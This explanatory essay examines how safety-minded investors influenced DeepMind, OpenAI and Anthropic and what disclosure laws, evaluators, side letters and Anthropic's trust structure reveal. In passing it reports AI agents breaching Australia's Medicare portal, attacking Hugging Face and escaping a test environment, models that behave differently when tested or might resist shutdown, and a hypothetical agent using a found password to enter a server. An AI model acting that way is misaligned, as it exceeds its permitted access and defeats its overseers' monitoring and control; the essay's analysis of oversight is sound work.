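He also called Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". He praised its method of training models to follow a written set of principles, and its decision to hold back its first chatbot. Anthropic has said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. The delay was costly in a competitive market, and it is the kind of restraint a safety-minded investor would want. There is no public evidence that an investor asked for it, though one may have done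 so privately.

The experience seems to have changed Tallinn's plans more than Anthropic's. By 2023, he thought the best solution was for governments to limit the computing power companies may use to train new models. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024.

Moskovitz also invested in the first round, reportedly on Karnofsky's advice. In October 2025, he told Stratechery he was a board observer at Anthropic (*An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*). This is the best public evidence that any of its early safety-minded backers still had regular access to the board several years later.

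Moskovitz has said more about how his views changed than about what he saw at Anthropic. When he began investing in AI in 2012, he dismissed the dangers as science fiction. He thought developers would build powerful systems on isolated computers and turn them off if something went wrong. Instead, he told Stratechery, "the very first thing we do is connect it to the Internet", which anyone following the industry could have noticed without owning shares.

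He also said that making AI more capable can make it more dangerous, even in safety research, and that he still hadn't resolved this tension. He and others discuss it a lot, and those discussions may well have affected what Anthropic did. But an observer normally has to keep board business confidential, so his silence about particular decisions is weak evidence either way.

Even with access to the board, Moskovitz had trouble finding time. He ran Asana, a software company, until 2025, and said he found it increasingly difficult to do justice to both Asana and his philanthropy. He would disagree with his grantmaking staff about AI but not have time to develop his side of the argument. After stepping down, he started building things with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that any customer can use. Building with it gave him "a much more native understanding" of the technology.

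Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He therefore has less to gain personally from a higher share price, although it would give the charity more to spend. He still described himself as an observer that October. It is unclear whether the role continued after Anthropic listed its shares, but any contractual right to it would normally have ended then.

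### FTX's non-voting shares

The largest of these early investments gave the investor the least formal power. About a year after Anthropic's first funding round, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in the company, four times the total raised in that round. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and counts AI among the main dangers to humanity. He presumably also hoped to make money.

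Anthropic isn't known to have changed anything at FTX's request. A $500 million investor can usually speak to a founder directly, so Bankman-Fried may have given advice in private. If he did, he had little time to follow it up before FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

The managers' job was to get as much money as possible for FTX's customers and other creditors, so they had no reason to prefer buyers who cared about safety. Shares can also pass to people who may not care about safety when a backer dies, divorces or needs cash. FTX's shares had no voting rights, which probably protected Anthropic, because the new owners couldn't use them to elect directors.

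### What Anthropic's backers thought it had promised

Early supporters of Anthropic also relied on what its leaders told them. Several came away believing that the company would not advance the *frontier*, meaning it would not release models more capable than the best already available.

The clearest first-hand account comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI who was not one of these backers. He wrote that he had discussed Anthropic's plans with Dario Amodei at some length in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build very powerful models for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. He thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy.

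Moskovitz reportedly had the same impression. His statement saying so is no longer public and is known mainly through people who had read it, so it is weaker evidence than Gwern's account. If true, it is more important, because Moskovitz had invested in the company.

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than the best existing models. Some readers replied that the improvement was small and that Anthropic might have been exaggerating it for marketing. Later models made this argument harder to defend.

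Anthropic employees disputed that the company had promised not to advance the frontier. One wrote that he had looked into its strategy before joining and never got the impression that it would hold back. He thought the plan was to consider carefully when to release models and to improve them for the sake of safety research. Others said holding back might have been a priority for a while but was never an explicit commitment.

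Anthropic's own statement from March 2023 partly supports each side. Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. An investor could reasonably have been reassured by that, but the statement only described what Anthropic had done and wanted, and didn't rule out releasing a better model later.

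Amodei may have been unclear, his listeners may have heard what they hoped to hear, or he may have changed his mind. Some critics suspect that he misled them. The public evidence doesn't settle this. One reader guessed that the plan changed around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after Gwern's conversation. If so, the first backers now owned shares in a company that had dropped the strategy they invested under.

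Anthropic gave prospective investors a fairly clear picture of its new strategy. A fundraising presentation that leaked to the press in April 2023 described plans to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Earlier investors may also have seen the presentation, but many people in the AI safety community learned of the strategy from a journalist.

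Informal promises are hard to enforce even when everybody remembers them the same way. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive tells an investor over dinner that the company will never release the most powerful model on the market. Two years later, its new model is the best at programming and the third best at mathematics. The investor may feel betrayed, but the two of them can honestly disagree about whether Larkfield broke its promise.

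With a covenant, both sides would at least have had to agree on a definition and on whom the company had to tell if its plans changed. The investor probably can't rely on the conversation in court either, because investment contracts commonly include a clause replacing all earlier understandings. None of Anthropic's early backers is known to have obtained a covenant about the frontier.

### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy

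Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was much more specific. It described the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing more dangerous models, and included a pledge to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Christiano, by then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, defended such policies that autumn. He argued that they made a pause more likely if developers couldn't put protective measures in place quickly enough.

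Anthropic's policy was public, so investors didn't have to rely on their memory of a conversation. But the company could change it, and in February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause. Without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards.

A reasonable argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops and less careful ones continue, the world may end up with equally powerful AI and worse safeguards. But companies in a close race rarely have a significant lead, so a pledge with this condition may never apply. No one who invested partly because of the original pledge is known to have had a right to vote on adding the condition.

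Directors and observers may have seen the new policy before Anthropic published it, and some may have argued for changes. Because the policy was public, everyone else could compare it with the old version once it was out. This was an advantage over the supposed promise about the frontier, which people could only argue about afterwards.

Within three months of dropping its formal promise to pause, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model, though not at Tallinn's direct request. In an interview Manifold released on 21 May 2026, Tallinn welcomed the delay and hoped it would relieve the pressure on other companies to release everything quickly.

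### A gift for a stated purpose

The result of Tallinn's support for a much smaller company is easier to trace. His investment firm owned just under 9 percent of Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. He also gave Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and $316,000 in March 2020, according to Kahn. The money paid for research on making AI systems fair, private, robust and easier to understand.

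Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said Tallinn's gifts had helped the company hire several AI safety experts. That is the company's own account, and Faculty wasn't competing to build the most powerful models. The gifts were also mainly for work on present-day problems, although Tallinn thought some of it would help with more powerful AI later. But he could check whether Faculty had hired anyone, which is much easier than working out whether a conversation with a founder changed a company's strategy.

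### The cases compared

The table leaves out Faculty. "No known change" means no public evidence links a particular company decision to the backer, who may still have influenced the company privately.

| Backer and company | What the backer wanted | Rights or access | What the backer learned or changed | What ended or weakened the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, DeepMind | A voice, and fewer investors who didn't care about the danger | About 1 percent; reportedly a board seat | Got to know the chief executive; no known change | Sale to Google in 2014 |
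| Musk, DeepMind | To keep an eye on AI | Shares | No known change; he later co-founded a competitor | Sale to Google in 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | A role in safety and governance | Board seat and planned weekly visits, with a $30 million grant | Kept raising safety and governance; may have helped shape the for-profit structure | Karnofsky left the board in 2021 |
| Tallinn, Anthropic | A safety-focused company, and a director who shared his worries | Led the first round; no board seat | Muehlhauser joined the board; Tallinn saw a gap between leaders' private concern and public actions | Muehlhauser left in 2024; the board and company grew |
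| Moskovitz, Anthropic | Safer AI, though he was unsure how to weigh the risk of adding capabilities | Board observer, at least in 2025 | No known change; he may have seen much that he can't discuss | Limited time until 2025; any contractual right to observe probably ended with the listing |
| FTX, Anthropic | Probably both profit and safer AI | $500 million of non-voting shares | No known change | Bankruptcy in 2022; the shares were sold in 2024 |

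## Can public disclosure and outside evaluators fill the gap?

Most of what the backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic learned came through friendships or board access that few other investors could get. Public documents and outside testers can, in principle, give the same facts to everyone, including people who own no shares. AI companies now publish far more about safety than they did when Jaan Tallinn first invested in DeepMind, but it is still hard to tell from what they publish whether a company skipped a particular test.

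### What Anthropic told the public before it listed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. The document became public on 26 October, after five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That left 24 days before the shares started trading. During those weeks, a columnist sent the company questions for Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Anthropic didn't answer them, citing the "quiet period" rules that restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares.

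The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and runs to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. It would take almost five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new ones could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

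In a September draft that leaked to the press, Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* explains that more capable models increasingly recognize when someone is watching them and change their behavior. A model that behaves well in 300 attempts may therefore behave worse with customers, even if the testers did everything right. Anthropic itself has this problem, and an investor who obtained its complete test records would have it too.

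According to the same report, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" in the draft but didn't say how much it cost. Earlier in September, Anthropic had published a partial figure elsewhere, saying that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during a sample week in July.

This number is useful but easy to misread, because it leaves out the computing power that Anthropic uses to serve customers. Safety's share of the total is therefore smaller. If research took a third of the company's computing power (an invented share), safety would get 2 percent. The sample also covers only one week, and somebody at Anthropic had to decide which projects counted as safety. Some projects are hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. An investor would learn more if Anthropic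 published the same measurement every quarter, using the same definition of safety work.

The most specific safety disclosure came in an amendment on 2 November, a week after the first public version. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not found that any current model was past the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. But the company acknowledged that it hadn't always recognized such acceleration promptly.

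A safety-minded investor could use this disclosure. It concerns a named threshold in a published policy, and small investors received it at the same time as everyone else outside the company. They had 17 days to consider it before trading began.

thezvi was less impressed by the filing as a whole, complaining that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing has 93 pages of risks, but most of them cover topics such as competition, regulation and keeping staff.

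SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 with a much shorter risk section than Anthropic's. It filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, so readers presumably got even less information about xAI's safety. But page counts are poor evidence of how safely a company works, because Anthropic's section may be longer due to greater risks, more candid managers or more cautious lawyers.

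### Why a prospectus can leave out the tests

US securities law protects people who are deciding whether to buy shares. A company has to describe the main factors that make the investment risky, and it is liable if the prospectus contains a false statement of a material fact or misleadingly omits one. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to the decision. Danger to the public counts only so far as it could affect the value of the shares. It could often reduce that value through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, which is why Anthropic's warnings tend to end by describing possible harm to its business or reputation.

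The State of AI, a little-known site, argues that a warning about existential risk is more credible in a prospectus, where it carries legal liability. Before that, Anthropic risked little by talking about the subject and even helped its brand. The argument is right, but liability also encourages companies to warn about everything, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed and loses little by adding another warning. Anthropic wrote that it could give no assurance that its efforts to reduce the risks would succeed, which a company could honestly write whether it did excellent testing or hardly any.

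Suppose Larkfield had been preparing to go public when it skipped its biology trial. Its lawyers might have written, "We may not complete every planned evaluation before releasing a model." A reader would take this for ordinary caution and wouldn't learn that the company had already skipped a trial.

Courts have sometimes objected to warnings of this kind. In 2018, Google discovered a software bug that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let the main claims go ahead, partly because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead people if it has already happened. Larkfield's sentence has the same weakness, but its shareholders would have to find out about the skipped trial and then show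 that skipping one trial was material.

SEC staff don't check the tests or inspect laboratories either. National Law Review explains that when they review a draft, they may ask the company to clarify its accounting policies, support its business claims or say more about a risk. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

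Listed companies must keep reporting, so Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. They must also announce certain events within days, such as a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive, but skipping a safety test isn't one of them.

### What AI laws make public

Several newer laws deal with AI safety directly. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

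Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The duty to follow the framework may matter more to investors than the duty to publish it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Larkfield were large enough for the law to cover it, and its framework included the five-day biology trial, skipping the trial could break the law. Directors would have more reason to ask about the trial, and a shareholder suing them for failing to monitor the company would have a stronger case.

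But Larkfield's revenue was $41 million in its best quarter, far below the threshold of $500 million a year, so it doesn't have to publish or follow a framework. The same is true of most startups at the stage when a wealthy individual can still buy 2 percent. The exemption spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means that investors get the least help from the law in the years when they can afford a stake.

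Developers may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they have to describe what they removed and why. Some of the most useful information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, including reports of critical safety incidents, usually due within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The public can't get these through the state's open-records law. From 2027, the office is to publish an anonymized annual summary of the incident reports.

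New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union has required developers to document their general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and regulators have been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They send most of these documents to the EU's AI Office, which must protect confidential information. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where this would help to assess or reduce the risks.

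| Law | Applies from | Anyone can read | Only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Incident reports |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A summary of the training data; some safety summaries | Technical documentation; full safety reports; serious incidents |

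Shareholders belong in the third column with the general public, because none of these laws gives someone who owns 10 percent of a company any information that the public can't download.

Some of that secrecy protects the public, and reporting to officials helps investors indirectly if it makes companies more careful. But an investor choosing between two companies can't tell which one has filed more incident reports.

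Under all three laws, the company reports on its own conduct. Illinois has gone further with an audit law. An auditor who could read the head of evaluations' memo, or asked the biologists for their invoice, would probably discover that Larkfield's trial hadn't taken place. How much an audit helps a shareholder depends on how much of the auditor's report the company has to publish.

### System cards and outside testers

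The system card that comes with a new model is usually the best public source on its tests. The better cards describe the methods in enough detail for a specialist to criticize them, and some include outside testers' findings. But the developer writes the card, decides which tests to describe and how to word a bad result, and typically publishes it on the day of release, too late for an investor to ask for a delay.

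Anthropic also writes risk reports, which cover its models together and come out every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets rules for what these reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. A risk report doesn't block a release, whatever it concludes. Some people at Anthropic see this as an advantage, because staff have less reason to soften a finding that won't stop a launch. They may be right that this makes the reports more honest, but an investor who wants dangerous models held back would presumably prefer a report that could block a release.

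Independent evaluators can check some of a company's claims. METR, a nonprofit, tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to itbb in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR has deliberately found donors outside the usual circle of AI safety funders. But the companies give METR access voluntarily, and it could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. METR has pointed out that companies have no legal obligation to give an outside organization the access it needs.

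This doesn't mean METR softens its findings. An investor can still learn something from how long a company gave its evaluators with the model, whether they could test it with its refusals switched off, and whether the company could edit their report before publication. Some of this information is in system cards and evaluators' reports, and an investor can ask the company for the rest without demanding trade secrets.

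Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's center for testing AI models, has criticized the companies for writing their own auditing standards and choosing their own evaluators. The center he led also relies on companies to submit models voluntarily.

### Who pays for the ratings?

An investor with one hour a year to assess a company's safety might prefer a single score, and several organizations now grade AI companies. One of the best known, SaferAI, scores 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear power, itbb reports. Anthropic consistently comes first, but its scores are low and have fallen from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7.

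An investor who consults SaferAI's ratings before buying Anthropic shares is relying on an organization funded mainly by Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the rating method, and SaferAI has no published policy on conflicts of interest. In this case, the falling scores are decent evidence that the raters aren't just favoring Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell what the scores would have been with a different funder.

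According to itbb, Tallinn is also an observer on Anthropic's board. He left that question open when Steve Hsu raised it. If he attended board meetings, he may for a time have known more about Anthropic than the raters he was funding, without being free to tell them.

The money behind AI safety organizations comes from very few people. itbb estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides roughly 30 to 40 percent of traceable AI safety funding. Its main funder is Dustin Moskovitz, whose charity holds his former Anthropic stake. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. itbb found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grant.

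The estimate is rough because itbb gives $336 million as the grantmaker's spending on AI safety since 2017 and, later in the same essay, as its spending on all causes since 2011. They can't both be right. The general picture is more reliable because it rests on relationships that the people involved have disclosed.

This kind of scrutiny is also fragile because it has few funders. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety methods, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and kept working by spending its reserves. A safety-minded investor who can't get information from a company could pay for outside testing instead, and a second large donor would make testers less dependent on the first. But if the donor owns shares in the companies being tested, the donation creates another conflict of interest.

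A more basic limit of ratings is that raters work mainly from what companies publish, so a company can raise its score by writing a better policy. Larkfield's five-day biology trial would have earned it credit on any list of good practices, and a rater would have had no reason to take that credit away on 14 May.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company, might have noticed that the biologists hadn't come. Someone who worked at Larkfield every week would know what day they were due. They would also hear the explanation from the people involved before the release, while it could still be delayed.

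In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down the most advanced work and to let outsiders scrutinize safety incidents. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will carry out only this part of the plan alone, because it thinks the rest works only if the whole industry takes part.

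Amodei put it more strongly at the opening bell on the day of the listing. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", he said, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). He added that the company wouldn't bend to business pressure. Outsiders can't check a promise like this from release dates, which don't show whether a model needed more time, but someone inside the company might be able to check it.

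It is unclear whether embedded evaluators have started work at either company. It is also unclear who will receive their reports, which matters more to an investor. If the evaluators report only to managers, shareholders will learn nothing new. If they report to the board, their reports become board materials, which an Anthropic shareholder could try to get under Delaware's inspection law. If they publish their findings, even in summary and some months late, people can compare them with the system cards.

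Whether outside evaluators can fill the gap will depend largely on their contracts. An investor reading about a new appointment might check who can dismiss the evaluator, whether the evaluator sees models before employees start using them, and whether the evaluator may say publicly that the company refused them access.

### How soon could investors have heard about the Medicare breach?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Later that month, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach at the United Nations, and OpenAI apologized.

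The terms of OpenAI's agreements with its investors are private, and the public doesn't know what the company told those investors or when. But the dates can be compared with the standard venture contract, which requires quarterly accounts within 45 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could a report to investors have mentioned the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | No, OpenAI didn't know |
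| 30 June | The second quarter ends | No |
| August | OpenAI learns of the breach | Yes, from that day |
| 14 August | Second-quarter accounts due | Only if OpenAI had learned of it by then |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | Yes, in a special notice |
| 14 November | Third-quarter accounts due | Yes |

If OpenAI found out about the breach on, say, 20 August, the first quarterly report that could have included it was due on 14 November, 149 days after the breach and about seven weeks after Albanese's speech. An investor who relied on such reports would have heard about it from the news first. Even the November report wouldn't have had to include it, because the standard contract requires only financial accounts.

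A company can always tell its investors sooner, but it would have a fair reason to tell the affected government first and say little to anyone else until the portal was secure.

A stock market listing might not have helped much. Listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it fits poorly when the company's product breaks into someone else's systems.

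California's 15-day reporting deadline might not have applied either. Most of the incidents on the state's list involve death, injury or catastrophe. The list also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deadline would have covered the Medicare breach only if it fit that description, and OpenAI would then have reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, not to shareholders or the public.

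Much of what is known about this summer's incidents came out in other ways. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that the company, outside researchers or Albanese made public within two months. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the case may reveal more. Anthropic discovered that its own agents had escaped a test environment only when it searched its records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of that attack.

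Faster reporting rules can't help until the company itself knows about an incident. If an investor had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had entered any Australian government system, OpenAI could have honestly said no.

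## Which contract terms and company structures would let a backer see more?

A contract could have required OpenAI to tell its investors about the breach when it discovered it in August, though OpenAI couldn't have told them in July, before it knew. An investor can ask for such a term in a *side letter*, a separate agreement that gives one investor terms the others do not have. In the letter, the company could promise to report serious incidents and departures from its safety policy, share test results before a release, allow an audit by an agreed expert, and let the investor speak with safety staff.

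### What to ask for

The time limits and remedies in this table are suggestions that the two sides would negotiate.

| Term | Trigger | Recipient | Company's likely objection | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | The company learns of one; notice due within 72 hours | One named person at the investor | Early facts are often wrong, and a leak could alarm customers | An outside investigation at the company's expense |
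| Notice of departures from the safety policy | Someone skips or weakens a promised test; notice due before the release | The same person | It penalizes companies that write strict policies | A board observer's place for a year |
| Test results before release | A planned release; results due ten business days earlier | An expert the investor hires | Delay, leaks about the product and dangerous details | The investor may withhold its next payment |
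| Audit by an agreed expert | Once a year, and after a serious incident | The expert, who sends the investor a summary | Cost, staff time and trade secrets | A court order to admit the expert |
| Right to speak with safety staff | The investor's request, up to twice a year | The investor or its expert, with no manager present | Staff may feel pressed to take sides or reveal secrets | A board observer's place for a year |

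Notice of departures from the company's testing policy would probably have helped Larkfield's investor most. Before each release, the company could sign a statement confirming that it had run every test in the policy or listing those it hadn't. The format is familiar, since the standard venture contract already lets investors request a signed checklist about a tax break. Somebody at Larkfield would have had to sign the statement before 14 May and, unless they were willing to guess, would have asked the head of evaluations, who knew the biologists hadn't come. Larkfield's chief executive might also have learned of the skipped trial this way.

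The company's objection to this term has some merit. A startup with no testing policy would have no departures to report, while Larkfield would have to report one because it had promised a biology trial. The letter could address this by listing a few tests the company must run regardless of its policy and requiring notice when that policy changes.

Early test results would be more valuable and much harder to get. Larkfield might fear that the investor would campaign for a delay or tell a rival what was coming. It might agree to show the results only to a hired expert, who would tell the investor whether the tests supported the company's conclusion. This arrangement could also suit an investor who owns part of a competitor, since the investor would never see the technical details.

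The table omits damages, the usual remedy for breach of contract, because an investor who wasn't told about a skipped test may have lost no money. Larkfield's shares might even have risen when its model came out early. A court could order the company to hand over the missing notice, but customers would have been using the model for months by then. A right to sell the shares back at their original price would be a stronger remedy, but most startups would refuse it, and Delaware law restricts buybacks by companies that can't afford them.

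An investor who learns of an unannounced incident also takes on some risk, because selling shares to a buyer who doesn't know about it may break securities law. The investor usually has to keep the notice confidential, so the letter should expressly allow them to share it with a regulator. Any change to the letter should also require this investor's own consent, because a majority of major investors can rewrite the main agreement. The letter will probably still end when the company lists on a stock market, as ordinary information rights do.

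### A draft incident clause

An incident notice is harder to write than a statement about completed tests, because nobody can list every possible incident in advance. A short version might read:

> If the Company learns that one of its AI models has caused serious harm, or has gone beyond what staff allowed in a way that could have caused serious harm, the Company will tell the Investor in writing within 72 hours. It will explain what happened and when, which model was involved, and how the Company has responded. It may leave out details that would help someone repeat the event.

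Suppose a Larkfield programming agent is taking a routine test. It finds a password in an old file, logs in to a customer's server, reads a list of file names and logs out without changing anything. An engineer notices this in the logs at 6 p.m. on Friday and assumes somebody set up the test wrongly. The head of security hears about it at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

Because nobody was harmed, Larkfield has to report the event only if the agent went beyond what staff allowed and could have caused serious harm. Larkfield could argue that nobody had told the agent not to use passwords it found, and the investor could reply that nobody had allowed it to enter a customer's server. They could also disagree about the possible harm. The agent only read file names, but the same password might have let it delete the files, which would be much more serious if they were patient records.

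The deadline is unclear too. If Larkfield learned of the event when the engineer did, the notice was due at 6 p.m. on Monday, before the head of security had heard anything. If Larkfield learned of it only when the head of security did, the notice is due by 10 a.m. on Friday.

Three more sentences would settle most of this:

> A model goes beyond what staff allowed if it enters a computer system without the owner's permission. The Company learns of an event when any manager does. If the Company is unsure whether an event counts, it will give notice.

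The investor should now hear about the login by Friday morning, but may still not hear about it if an engineer never tells a manager, even if the engineer isn't trying to hide it. The last sentence could also produce too many notices. If there are 30 a year, an investor with ten hours a year for the company has 20 minutes for each notice and no time for anything else.

The longer clause would cover OpenAI's Medicare breach, since the agent entered a government portal without permission. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, so an investor with this clause would have heard by 3 September, a week before the Australian government did. The company could fairly object to telling an investor before the government. A better clause would let it tell the system's owner first, provided it did so within a few days.

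The incident clause doesn't cover the skipped biology trial, because no model did anything, so an investor with only that clause would not have known the trial was skipped.

### Who can get these terms?

A lead investor in an early round has the best chance of getting safety terms. Suppose Larkfield wants $10 million in its first round and one investor offers $6 million. The round might fail without that investor, so the founders have good reason to accept a page of safety terms. Years later, Larkfield seeks $200 million and receives offers of $600 million. If an investor offering $2 million, or 1 percent of the round, insists on a side letter, Larkfield can replace them with someone who will sign the standard documents.

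Larkfield's managers might do this even if they had nothing to hide, because a special term means more legal work and other investors may ask for the same one. Lead investors can be replaceable too. Jaan Tallinn has said that venture funds could have replaced him in Anthropic's first round, so his bargaining power came partly from the founders' preference for investors who cared less about profit.

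The largest investors negotiate special conditions. According to Rijo, the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus let Google tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. An investor could tie money to safety tests in the same way. Someone putting $2 million into a startup might pay half at once and half when an expert both sides accept confirms that the first model went through its promised tests. Holding back half would also leave the investor with some bargaining power after the deal, whereas paying in full would leave very little.

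Side letters are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many AI investments include safety terms. Some known arrangements come close to such terms. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat and a role in overseeing safety, and Microsoft had members on the group that reviewed OpenAI's models before release. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They needed the panel because some of their commercial rights depended on the answer, but the agreement shows that an AI company and its investor can accept outside experts' judgment on a technical question.

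Anthropic has agreed to give advance notice of certain actions, but to its Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of to investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's charter shortly before the listing. The charter required notice before actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust could try to stop them.

Small investors can improve their chances by asking together, or by persuading the lead investor to put a term in the main agreement that covers all major investors. The signed statement about tests is a better first request, because a company that has kept its promises gives up almost nothing by signing it.

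### Anthropic after its listing

An investor who can't get any of these terms may have to rely on other people to watch the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors earn profits. It became a public benefit corporation and added the trust to influence who its directors are. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

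The trust is designed to have five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, and its other members include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Two Anthropic executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board that the trust is meant to influence.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that after the listing, the trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Holders of the founders' Class F share and the public's Class A shares elect the other three. The founders have 50.1 percent of those votes, so they can decide all three seats. They choose how to vote by majority among themselves, so four of the seven founders can outvote all the public shareholders combined.

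The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it cannot choose alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors without anyone's consent and nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must agree before the fourth can join or leave the board. Head Topics expects the founders to control this committee. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it, which Nasdaq's rules allow because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company". If the trust and the founders disagree about a release, the trust can therefore be sure of choosing only three of the seven people who might vote on it.

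Even one empty board seat can end the trust's majority. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust first became a majority on 14 April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break ties.

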